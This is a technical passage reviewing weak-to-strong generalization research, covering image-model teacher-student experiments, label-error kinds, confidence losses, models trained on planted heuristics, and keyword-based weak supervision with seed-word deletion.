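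### Tests on pretrained image models

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments with five pretrained image models: ResNet-18, CLIP ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-L, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and MAE ViT-B/16. They froze each model's internal layers and trained only a classification head on top, so that its features stayed fixed, as in the theory. In each of the ten possible pairs, the model that was less accurate on the dataset was the teacher, so which model counted as stronger depended on the task. For example, CLIP taught DINOv2 on Waterbirds, but the roles were reversed on a dataset of faces.

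They used four datasets:

- Waterbirds has a minority share of 5%.
- BFFHQ has portraits in which nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men. The minority share is 0.5%, or 96 of 19,200 training images.
- BG-COCO, which they made themselves, has cats that mostly appear indoors and dogs that mostly appear in parks, with a minority share of 5%.
- ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object. Each one appears either on a background taken from another image of its own class or on a random background. Liu and colleagues count these two versions as minority shares of 0 and 0.5.

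All the test sets were balanced. The researchers reported both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group, so they reported only its average accuracy.

The teacher trained on balanced data in one set of tests and on data with the dataset's original imbalance in another. The researchers then varied η_u and recorded the gain (the student's accuracy minus the teacher's). The table shows how many of the ten model pairs had a gain that moved in the direction the theory predicts as η_u increased.

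| Dataset | Balanced teacher data: gain rose (average, worst group) | Imbalanced teacher data: gain fell (average, worst group) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10, 10 | 7, 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10, 9 | 8, 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9, 10 | 8, 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7, – | 9, – |

With a balanced teacher, more minority images helped the student in almost every case. But when the teacher's own data were imbalanced (last column), most students surprisingly did worse after training on a more balanced set of images, even on the worst group. Since η_u doesn't affect the teacher, a smaller gain over the teacher means the student was less accurate.

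With imbalanced teachers, 8 of 40 pairs did not show the predicted fall in average accuracy, and 8 of 30 did not show the predicted fall in worst-group accuracy. The theory allows for some of these exceptions, because the best η_u can differ from η_l when the two models represent the groups similarly. But nobody measured that similarity for the exceptional pairs, so the theory could also be wrong about them.

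With imbalanced teachers and equally imbalanced unlabeled data, the gain averaged over all pairs was positive on all four datasets. This is the most encouraging result on whether strong students copy shortcuts. The students trained only on a biased teacher's labels, for images where the cue nearly always agreed with the true label, yet on average they outperformed the teacher on balanced tests.

### Retraining on confident examples

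Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for cases where the two minority shares differ. It starts from a student already trained on all the weak labels and does not require knowing which group an image belongs to.

1. Measure how confident the student is on each unlabeled image, using the entropy of its predicted probabilities (low entropy means high confidence).
2. Keep a fraction of the images, those with the highest confidence.
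3. Train the student again on these images, still with the teacher's labels, using a loss called generalized cross-entropy.

If P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label, the generalized cross-entropy is

loss = (1 − P^q) / q

where q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log P, which grows without limit as P approaches 0. For larger q the loss can never exceed 1/q. The slope changes too, since the pull of each label on the student is P^q times what it would be under ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.9 keeps about 93% of its pull. A label to which it gives a probability of 0.01 keeps only about 4%. The student can thus hold on to a confident answer when the teacher's label contradicts it.

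The researchers tested the remedy with a balanced teacher and imbalanced unlabeled data, and with an imbalanced teacher and balanced unlabeled data. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary student as a percentage of that student's accuracy, so a 32% improvement would raise accuracy from 50% to 66%.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher, imbalanced unlabeled data (average, worst group) | Imbalanced teacher, balanced unlabeled data (average, worst group) |
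|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3%, 10.1% | 7.7%, 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5%, 4.1% | 3.1%, 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5%, 11.8% | 4.5%, 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2%, – | 11.2%, – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 combinations of dataset, setting and model pair. The three exceptions all involved MAE, with an imbalanced teacher and balanced unlabeled data. On BG-COCO, accuracy fell by 3.5% for MAE paired with DINOv2 and by 3.1% for MAE with ConvNeXt. On BFFHQ, it fell by 1.4% for MAE with CLIP. Pairs with MAE also had some of the largest improvements, up to 24%, so their results are hard to predict.

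On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues compared their remedy with the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which also rewards the student for agreeing with its own confident predictions. The remedy's average relative improvement was 3.4 to 5.9 percentage points larger, depending on the setting and the measure.

They also removed each part of the remedy in turn. With an imbalanced teacher, keeping all the images instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while using ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1.0. With a balanced teacher, the two effects were closer in size. Dropping the selection reduced accuracy by 2.8 to 5.0 points, and dropping the new loss reduced it by 1.0 to 3.5.

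The first of these results fits the theory well. When the teacher was imbalanced and the unlabeled data balanced, the images the student was most confident about came almost entirely from the majority group, and both models nearly always labeled them correctly. Selecting these images brings η_u back down toward η_l. The remedy works here largely by discarding the minority images. Someone correcting for an imbalance would normally do the opposite, and discarding these images makes sense only because the teacher labels them badly.

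The same explanation doesn't work for a balanced teacher. If the confident images also come mostly from the majority group in that setting, selection moves η_u further from η_l, and the theory predicts harm, but selection helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that the student is confident when all the relevant features are clearly visible, so training on those images keeps it from relying on any single feature. That is plausible, but the ablations show only that selection helps, not why.

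The researchers chose the fraction of images and the value of q by searching over several values of each. Where they needed a validation set, they took it from the balanced test data, which have true labels. A developer who has only weak labels would need another way to choose these values.

### How far the results reach

In this theory, all of the "biased" teacher's error comes from fitting noise in a limited sample. Both models can represent the true function exactly, and with unlimited labeled data the teacher would learn it perfectly, however small the share of minority examples. If many teachers trained on different samples, their errors would average out to zero, so the teacher is not biased in the statistical sense.

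A rule labeler's errors are different because the rule makes the same mistakes however much data there is. The theorems therefore don't address whether a student would copy a consistent labeling heuristic. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another analysis of linear regression, separates a teacher's random error from the error caused by what the teacher is structurally unable to represent. In that analysis, the student can filter out the random error, but the structural error limits its performance.

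The cow-and-camel theory also leaves out one of the main reasons to expect a strong student to outperform a weak teacher, which is that the student has knowledge the teacher lacks. Lei, one of the three researchers behind the theory, gives this as one explanation in *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The theory assumes both models have everything they need for the task, so the student does better only because it uses data more efficiently.

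The image experiments are somewhat broader than the theorems, since real teachers may make consistent errors as well as random ones. How much of each they made is unknown, but one could find out by training several teachers on different samples of the same data and checking whether they mislabel the same images. If they mostly did, the experiments would be more informative about systematic shortcuts than the theory is.

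The experiments are also limited because they train only the classification head, while ordinary fine-tuning can also change how available the animal and the background are to the model. The researchers chose datasets close to what the models had seen in pretraining, reasoning that weak-to-strong training needs useful features to start from. A student with poorer features for the task might depend much more on the background.

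All the real data were images. Liu and colleagues expect the mechanisms to apply more widely, but the closest work on text concerns knowledge distillation, where a larger teacher usually trains a smaller student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examines whether methods that make a teacher less reliant on spurious cues still work after distillation. For text, it tests the models on hard examples constructed so that the usual cues fail. Its students are smaller than its teachers, so it cannot show whether greater ability would help a student avoid relying on the cue.

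*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) also studies distillation, using language models. It considers surface features such as vocabulary and sentence style in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its theory assumes that the teacher's sensitivity to surface features on an example is unrelated to how far the student is from the teacher's underlying judgment on that example. This assumption would fail if the teacher relied more on surface features when examples were harder, as when a rater uses a word list only for ambiguous reviews.

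## Experiments that vary the kind of label error

Burns and colleagues ran the first experiments on how the kind of label error affects weak-to-strong training, which they reported in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They kept the share of wrong labels the same and changed which examples were mislabeled.

### Errors that a student can reproduce

The simplest tests used SciQ, a set of science questions, each with a proposed answer to judge as right or wrong. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. The supervisor and student were both linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of these numbers. The supervisor received only the first k numbers and the student received all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the other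 numbers zero weight.

Each supervisor trained on 10,000 true labels and then labeled another 13,000 questions. The researchers compared three kinds of label:

- With the supervisor's own labels, the student barely improved on the supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor on far more test questions than the supervisor got right, so it was copying mistakes. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the data were limited and training included a light penalty on large weights.
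- With true labels flipped at random to the same accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- For a mixture, they took the supervisor with k = 300 and flipped some of its labels at random. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

Li and Cai's theorem for linear students predicts the first result. Because the student can represent everything the supervisor can, ‖e_out‖² equals A, and the student's error equals the supervisor's. The theorem does not cover logistic regression, which these probes used, but the outcome was close to what it predicts.

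PGR can also be misleading for this mixture. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate, random flips change a fifth of its labels, and the ceiling is 90%. The labels are then 68% accurate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A student that undoes only the flips reaches 80%. With the labels' accuracy as the baseline, its PGR is 0.55, although it has corrected none of the systematic errors.

### Equal error rates, different examples

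Burns and colleagues then moved to a range of language tasks. For each one they started from true labels and flipped as many as a weak model gets wrong. They chose the examples to flip in five ways:

- at random
- the longest prompts, counted in characters
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the ceiling model, trained on true labels, was least confident
- the examples that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence

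A sixth set used the weak model's own labels. All six sets were equally accurate, but the students trained on them varied widely in how well they generalized and in how much they benefited from methods meant to help them.

Learning also progressed differently for each kind of error. When a weak model made the errors, students often learned the target concept first and the errors later. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much sooner. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

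A classifier outputs the label it assigns the highest probability, which helps explain the difference. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the most probable label is still correct for every kind of example. But when the wrong labels all fall on the longest prompts, the most probable label for those prompts is wrong.

Flipping the labels on long prompts makes length predict which labels are wrong, whereas a supervisor that judged by length would make it predict the labels themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. In one label set, sentiment is unrelated to length and the labels on the 200 longest reviews are flipped. In the other, a supervisor calls the longer half positive and is wrong about 200 reviews, spread evenly over all lengths. The table shows how many of the labels three possible students would match.

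| What the student learned | Labels flipped on the 200 longest | Length heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 80% | 80% |
| Length alone | 50% | 100% |
| Sentiment, reversed for the 200 longest | 100% | 68% |

The flipped labels are harder to fit than a length heuristic, because a student has to work out the sentiment and then reverse it for long reviews, rather than just detect length. Since students learned the flipped labels quickly, they would probably learn a length heuristic at least as quickly. But Burns and colleagues didn't test one, and the flipped labels can't show whether a student would ignore sentiment and rely on length, because no student can fit those labels without using sentiment.

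Errors may also do more damage where the student is already wrong. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies vision-language models that train on examples they generate themselves, measures this overlap as

δ = Cov(L, M) / Var(M)

where L records whether the label for a question is wrong and M whether the model got that question wrong before training. If both are simply yes or no, δ is the label error rate on questions the model got wrong minus the rate on questions it got right. Take a model that starts out wrong on 20% of questions and receives 20% wrong labels. If the errors fall exactly on its own mistakes, δ is 1. If they are random, δ is 0, and if they all fall on questions it got right, δ is −0.25. The argument in *SIMIT* is that random errors leave the best answer unchanged up to a substantial rate, while errors on the model's own failures reinforce them.

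Flipping the labels on the ceiling model's least confident examples probably gives a positive δ, and flipping them on its most confident correct examples probably gives a negative δ. Errors with a negative δ can still do harm, because they contradict the student where its knowledge is best, and a student that learns to predict them has to give wrong answers whenever it is sure.

### The confidence loss

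To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answers. For an example with weak label w,

loss = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, ŷ)

Here f is the student's predicted probability of a positive label, CE is cross-entropy, and ŷ is the student's current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The researchers choose the cutoff for rounding so that exactly half of each batch counts as positive, which assumes that the two classes are equally common.

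The same loss can take the form

loss = CE(f, (1 − α)w + αŷ)

so the student trains toward a blend of the supervisor's label and its own answer. If the supervisor gives probability p to the student's current answer, the blended target for that answer is

(1 − α)p + α

If the supervisor is certain the student is wrong (p = 0), the target equals α. The target then favors the supervisor's answer at α = 0.25, but at α = 0.75 the student can keep its own answer with 75% confidence. Small models usually give less extreme labels. With p = 0.3, for example, the target exceeds one half once α is above about 0.29.

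The loss reinforces whatever answer the student has reached by the time α is large. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. If the student has learned the target concept by then but not the supervisor's errors, the loss helps it avoid learning them. If it has already learned the errors, ŷ equals the weak label, and both terms of the loss train the student to keep copying them.

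On 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. In a handful of cases, it matched the true labels more often than its training labels. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also helped little, or did harm, when supervisor and student were close in size.

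The confidence loss has shown little benefit in tests on smaller open models. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion). The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

Mallen and Belrose (2024) used the same pair of models in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* to study how to divide a budget between weak labels and accurate ones. At the two smallest budgets where they tested the confidence loss, all the labels were weak. Accuracy was 59% with the loss and 60% without it at the smaller budget, and 69% with it and 70% without it at the larger, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points. Those budgets paid for no more than about 170 and 650 labels, so the students may hardly have begun to learn their supervisor's errors.

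Both results are compatible with the original ones, because Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly this size. The large improvement for large students still lacks independent confirmation.

Burns and colleagues tried other ways to prevent copying, including dropout, a stronger penalty on large weights, and the generalized cross-entropy that Liu and colleagues later used in their remedy. None of them helped noticeably. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at reproducing the supervisor, especially early in training, but did not improve their final accuracy. The researchers note that such methods could matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well. Students can do this when the labels come from a simple heuristic, but the students in these experiments were poor at fitting the errors of small models.

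### Writing the weak label into the prompt

In another test, Burns and colleagues made the weak labels as easy as possible to copy. They added "I think this is {weak_label}. What do you think?" to every prompt, filling in "correct" or "incorrect" according to the weak model's prediction, so a student could match its training labels by reading one word. The table gives the average PGR.

| Training loss | Original prompts | Weak label in the prompt |
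|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The supervisor, the student and the student's knowledge of each task were the same in both columns. The added sentence alone removed nearly all of the student's gain. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, which fits the large spread around its average, but it helped very little on most.

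The timing of α is a likely explanation. On the original tasks, the student needs many examples to pick up a small model's odd mistakes, and can learn the target concept first. But it needs very little training to learn a word that always matches the label. By the time α gives the student's own answers much weight, they probably already match the supervisor's. If this is right, the confidence loss would help with a keyword labeler only when the student learns sentiment before the keywords.

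### Did stronger students really copy less?

Burns and colleagues' main experiments, with small models as supervisors, have led to two opposite conclusions about copied errors.

The optimistic view rests on a trend with model size. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, especially when the supervisor was wrong. This happened even though the larger students had more capacity to imitate and were trained on the same objective, without early stopping. The trend also held when the researchers measured cross-entropy instead of agreement. They concluded that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. If so, imitation of supervisor errors might become less of a problem as students improve.

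EleutherAI interprets this in terms of priors and evidence. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a strong prior toward the truth. On this account, a limited number of labels may not overcome that prior, but more labels could.

One reason for the pessimistic conclusion is that students still copied their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the training data once. It was therefore learning errors that carried over to new examples, not just memorizing individual labels. Stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaked would have made PGR on the language tasks 15 percentage points higher than it was at the end of training.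 The confidence loss reduced this overfitting considerably.

Critics have also made a rough calculation from the published plots. If the supervisor is right on 60% of examples, and the student agrees with it on 90% of those and 70% of the rest, then the student is wrong on 34% of all examples. This includes 28% where it makes the same mistake as the supervisor and 6% where the supervisor was right.

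This overstates the copying, because some examples are hard and a student trained on true labels would get many of them wrong too. We can separate copied errors from errors caused by difficulty by checking how often that student, the ceiling model, is wrong on the same examples. Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling model is wrong on 5% of the examples the supervisor got right and 30% of those the supervisor got wrong.

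| | Student's error | Ceiling model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Supervisor wrong | 28 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| Total | 34 points | 15 points | 19 points |

In this example the student's PGR is 0.24, close to what Burns and colleagues found with ordinary training. Weak labels account for 19 of the student's 34 points of error, and 16 of those 19 are on examples the supervisor mislabeled. So copying can cause most of the error that weak labels add even if it explains less than half of the student's total error. Copying can also become less common as students get larger, so the two sides' claims about the past results are compatible.

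Larger students might copy fewer of the weak supervisor's errors for two reasons, which have different implications for future students. If they copy less because they know the task better, the trend should continue. If they copy less because nothing has taught them to predict a particular small model, the trend could reverse when people supply the labels, since people may be easier to imitate (the imitation saliency problem). Writing the weak label into the prompt separates these explanations, because it makes the label trivial to predict without changing what the students know. Doing so removed nearly all of the gain, so knowing the task was evidently not enough to protect the students. But the test was extreme, since no real supervisor's judgment is that easy to predict.

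Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) reach a similar conclusion theoretically in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their analysis, a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. A student that became better at fitting those mistakes could therefore perform worse.

Less agreement does not guarantee a better student either. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, where models predicted the best move, larger students again agreed less with their supervisors, but for a given supervisor, performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student grew. When students learned to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, larger ones also agreed less with their supervisors, but PGR was usually only about 10%.

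Size can have the opposite effect when labels come in the prompt and no training takes place. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) gave Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters 16 labeled examples and flipped a growing share of the labels. The larger models were more easily swayed by the flipped labels, while the smaller ones relied more on what they had learned in pretraining. Reading 16 examples is a different process from fine-tuning on thousands, but the stronger models here were better at picking up a labeling pattern that contradicted their own knowledge.

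### Models trained on planted heuristics

Later experiments mostly support the finding that models learn errors when a simple rule produces them. They test the other 2023 results less directly. The experiments below did not compare different kinds of error at the same error rate or measure whether larger students copy a planted heuristic less.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models on labels that were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a planted rule when it contained "Bob". They built 12 datasets and fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to produce 96 "quirky" models.

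The table shows results for the hardest quarter of examples in six of the datasets, averaged over models. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. For each name, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's last layer using that name's labels. They tested both kinds of probe against the true answers.

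| Question | Rule behind Bob's labels | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a negation, such as "not" or "never"? | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Is this the square of the number? | Is it the true square with the first digit raised by one? | 0.82 | 0.26 |
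| Is this city the regional capital? | Is it the region's most populous city? | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Did this person write the book? | Is the first name right? | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The sentiment rule is nearly the same as the word-list supervisor in the review example. Most positive reviews contain positive words, so even a perfect copy of the rule would score above chance. The sentiment score of 0.69 therefore does not mean that the models avoided learning the rule. In the squaring task, the models learned to rank wrong results above right ones.

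The last two rows look like exceptions. Mallen and colleagues report that these wrong labels were hard for the models to learn, and compare this to weak-to-strong generalization. The small gaps may have other causes. The largest city is often the capital, so a model that follows the rule still gives many true answers. The hard examples in the author task are books with few reader ratings, and the models did poorly on them even under Alice's name.

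Unlike an ordinary student, which trains only on the heuristic's labels, a quirky model also trains on true labels. The name in the prompt tells it whether to answer correctly (Alice) or follow the heuristic (Bob), so it never has to choose between the heuristic and the concept. The true labels may also help keep the concept available inside the model. Probes on the middle layers, trained only on easy questions with Alice's name, recovered up to 75% of the gap between Bob's answers and correct ones on hard questions.

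Pretrained models can learn many, but not all, fixed rules from examples alone. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) tested GPT-3 on 29 simple classification rules. The model exceeded 90% accuracy on only 5 of them when given examples in the prompt, but on 20 after fine-tuning, including 10 with perfect accuracy. These tasks had no competing target concept, so they measure whether a model can learn a labeler's fixed rule, not whether it would use that rule over a concept it has already learned.

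Another way to plant a cue is to leave the labels alone and remove the examples that conflict with the cue. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) did this with restaurant reviews that people had scored from 0 to 4. In the training set, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and the other reviews had lower scores. Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained to predict the scores. On a test set with the link reversed, it was less accurate than a model trained without the planted link. Telling the model during training to give higher scores for ambiance, and leaving out that instruction at test time, recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a similar design, with 4,038 training examples that fit the link and 4,279 test cases that break it.

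All the training labels in these two designs are correct, and the cue fits them as well as the concept does. Llama had already learned a great deal about sentiment and still relied partly on ambiance. Using a rule labeler would strengthen a student's incentive to use the cue.

Planted cues also affect reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) trained models to rate image quality while an added cue was either correlated with the human ratings or independent of them. It tested four cues, some related to quality and some not. When the cue still matched quality at test time, every model trained on a correlated cue ranked images better than its control, by 0.026 to 0.069 in rank correlation. When the researchers reversed the cue, all of these models did worse than their controls.

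The model's scores already shifted in response to some cues before this training. Training with independent cues reduced these shifts to below 0.01, while training with correlated cues increased them to more than 1.3. How strongly the model followed a cue therefore depended on this further training, not only on pretraining.

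## Keyword labelers and removing the cue during training

Planted heuristics resemble programmatic weak supervision, a common way to avoid labeling text by hand. People write simple rules, often based on keywords, that label some of the documents in a collection, and a pretrained classifier then trains on those labels. This approach gives evidence about what pretrained models learn from word lists and whether hiding the listed words changes what they learn.

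### How keyword rules become training labels

*A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. An expert reads a small sample of unlabeled documents and writes several labeling functions, which are short programs that take a document and return either a label or nothing. A typical one returns a label if the document contains a certain keyword. Others look up names in a database, run an existing sentiment tool, or pass on a crowdworker's judgment.

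A label model then merges the functions' outputs into one training label per document. The simplest label model takes a majority vote. More complex ones treat the true label as unknown and estimate each function's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. According to Lang and colleagues, most of these do not significantly outperform a majority vote once the final classifier has trained on the labels.

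The word-list supervisor in the review example labels every review, because it calls a review negative when it finds no listed word. Labeling functions more often abstain in that case. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a review that contains "incredible" gets a positive label, one that contains "horrible" gets a negative label, and the rest get no label, so the student has no rule to copy on them.

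The outcome then depends on the student. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, can put large weights on "incredible" and "horrible" and none on anything else. It then fits every weak label but has no basis for classifying reviews without either word. Lang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents sentences by their meaning. This student was more accurate than its labels and did reasonably well on the unlabeled reviews.

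Their explanation is that texts with similar meanings are close together in such a representation. "Incredible how dull this was" gets a positive label, but it is close to negative reviews that contain "horrible" and are labeled correctly. A classifier that treats neighbors alike can't fit the wrong label without also misclassifying some of those reviews. This protects the student only while the keyword has little influence on its representation, and full fine-tuning could increase that influence.

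### Why several rules are safer than one

*Language Models in the Loop* (2022) describes an earlier approach that labeled data with a single heuristic and assumed the labels were correct. Combining several heuristics makes the labels more accurate and changes which feature best predicts them.

Suppose three rules each get 80% of reviews right, and whether one errs on a review has nothing to do with whether the others do. A majority vote is then right when at least two rules are right:

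0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Any one rule agrees with the vote only 84% of the time, because the other two sometimes outvote it.

| Source of the labels | Labels that match sentiment | Labels that match the best single rule |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 80% | 100% |
| Majority of three independent rules | 90% | 84% |
| Majority of three rules, two of them identical | 80% | 100% |

With three independent rules, sentiment predicts the labels better than any one cue does. A student could still fit every label by learning all three cues and counting their votes, but that is more complicated than learning a single word list.

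The last row of the table shows how much depends on whether the rules are independent. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) notes that some methods assume the rules' guesses are independent once the true label is known. Three lists of favorable words would probably break this assumption, since all of them would misread the same sarcastic reviews. *Language Models in the Loop* warns that heuristics may have more systematic biases and correlations than human annotators do. Some label models correct for such correlations, using dependencies that the user specifies or that software infers from the rules' outputs or source code.

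Even finding good keywords is hard. *Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation* (Jin, Bhatia and Wanvarie, 2021) compared different sets of seed words, the keywords that stand for each class. One of its methods trains a simple classifier to assign about 90% of the documents containing a seed word to that word's class. On a task of separating international business news from economic news, the classifier's accuracy was 70.7% with the category names as seeds and 91.5% with words chosen by experts. For business and sports, the experts' words did worse, with 79.4% accuracy compared with 93.0% for the category names.

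This classifier did worse on sentiment than on topic. With expert words, it averaged 89.3% over four topic tasks, about 3 points below a classifier trained on true labels. On two sets of reviews it averaged 76.7%, nearly 14 points below one trained on true labels. Jin and colleagues suggest that reviewers sometimes express their opinion implicitly, so individual words are not enough to recognize it.

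They also developed a way to choose seed words without true labels. It trains a separate classifier from each candidate word and estimates each classifier's accuracy from how well it agrees with the others. In the economics task, this removed ambiguous words such as "purchases" and "growth" and raised accuracy from 79.3% to 81.7%. But the method can't detect an error that most of the classifiers share.

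### Keyword errors and random errors

*Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) studied the simplest keyword labeler. Each class has a short list of seed words, and a document gets the label of the class whose seed words appear in it most often. Documents without any seed words stay unlabeled.

The student was BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. The tests use two of the collections twice, once with a few broad topics and once with many narrow ones.

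| Dataset | Classes | Documents with a keyword label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 32,359 of 120,000 | 16.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups, broad | 5 | 7,671 of 17,871 | 12.5% |
| New York Times, broad | 5 | 9,460 of 13,081 | 11.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups, narrow | 17 | 10,455 of 17,871 | 25.7% |
| New York Times, narrow | 26 | 8,229 of 13,081 | 31.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 2 | 990 of 10,662 | 28.4% |

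A common way to clean such labels is to train a classifier on all of them and keep the ones it gives a high probability. If the classifier has learned the topics, it should give the wrong labels a low probability. With the keyword labels, BERT's probabilities poorly predicted which labels were correct.

To test whether the number of errors had made BERT's confidence uninformative, Dong and colleagues took the same documents with their true labels and flipped labels at random until they matched the keyword labels in overall error rate, error rate within each class, and how often each class was mislabeled as each other class. Burns and colleagues had also compared random flips with other errors, but matched only the overall error rate. With the randomly flipped labels, BERT's confidence did indicate which labels were correct, so neither the number of errors nor the classes they confused explains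 why it was uninformative with the keyword labels.

The two sets differ in which documents have the wrong labels. Under the keyword rule, a word in the text predicts the error, which is not true of random flips. The rule labels a newsgroup post complaining about pointless car options as computers because of the word "windows" in "power windows". It labels a report on a court order about abortion protests as science because of the word "circuit" in "circuit judge". A classifier that has learned the seed words is as confident in these wrong labels as in correct ones.

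The control leaves one other explanation open. Keyword errors might fall on documents whose content as a whole resembles the wrong class, while random flips fall anywhere. To rule this out, an experiment has to remove only the cue and keep the wrong labels and the rest of each document the same.

### Deleting the seed words

Dong and colleagues did this by deleting the seed words of the assigned class from each labeled document. The post about car options keeps its label, "computers", but loses the word "windows". The full procedure has four steps:

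1. Train BERT on the shortened documents with their keyword labels.
2. Use this classifier's confidence in each label to rank the labels. (Showing it the original documents at this step worked slightly better.)
3. Keep the more confident half of the labels and treat the other documents as unlabeled.
4. Train on the kept labels, add the model's most confident predictions for unlabeled documents as new labels, and repeat this five times.

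The new classifier's highest-ranked labels included fewer wrong ones, whatever fraction of the labels was kept. The documents and labels had not changed, so the seed words must have caused much of the false confidence.

In the review example, deleting the listed words would stop the student from fitting the labels by learning the list, unless the rest of the review hinted that a listed word had been there. Without such hints, judging sentiment would now give the lower loss, and the supervisor's systematic errors would have much the same effect as random ones.

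The next table gives the final accuracy in percent (strictly, the micro-averaged F1 score, which equals accuracy when each document has one label). The second column uses every keyword label. The next three use only the half of the labels that a classifier is more confident about, with the classifier trained on full texts, on texts without seed words, or on texts with words deleted at random. The last column is an ideal case that uses true labels to pick out the correct keyword labels.

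| Dataset | All labels | Full texts | Seed words deleted | Random words deleted | Only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 83.9 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups, broad | 80.5 | 78.9 | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| New York Times, broad | 87.8 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups, narrow | 68.2 | 64.4 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| New York Times, narrow | 73.0 | 45.8 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |
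| Rotten Tomatoes | 71.4 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 79.6 |

Selecting examples by ordinary confidence reduced accuracy on four of the six datasets, by as much as 27 points. Selecting confident examples had helped the student models in Liu and colleagues' image experiments, where the teachers made less consistent mistakes. A student trained on a keyword labeler's labels can be most confident on the examples where it has copied the keyword rule.

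Deleting the seed words before selection gave better results than using all the labels on every topic dataset, by 0.4 points on AG News and 4.6 to 8.7 on the others. It closed about half the gap to the ideal case on both sets of broad topics and somewhat less on the narrow ones. There was no sign of a benefit on Rotten Tomatoes, the only sentiment task. Accuracy there fell by a point, which is within the variation between runs.

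### Deleting words at random

A developer may not know the seed words, for instance because somebody else labeled the data and did not keep the rules. Dong and colleagues found that deleting a large share of all words at random works about as well as deleting the seed words. Random deletion gave better results than using all the labels on all six datasets, although the results on Rotten Tomatoes varied a lot between runs.

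The method relies on a document having few seed words and many other words that indicate its topic. Suppose it has n_s seed words and n_c informative words, and each word disappears with probability p. All the seed words go with probability p^(n_s), and at least one informative word stays with probability 1 − p^(n_c). The chance of both is

r = p^(n_s) (1 − p^(n_c))

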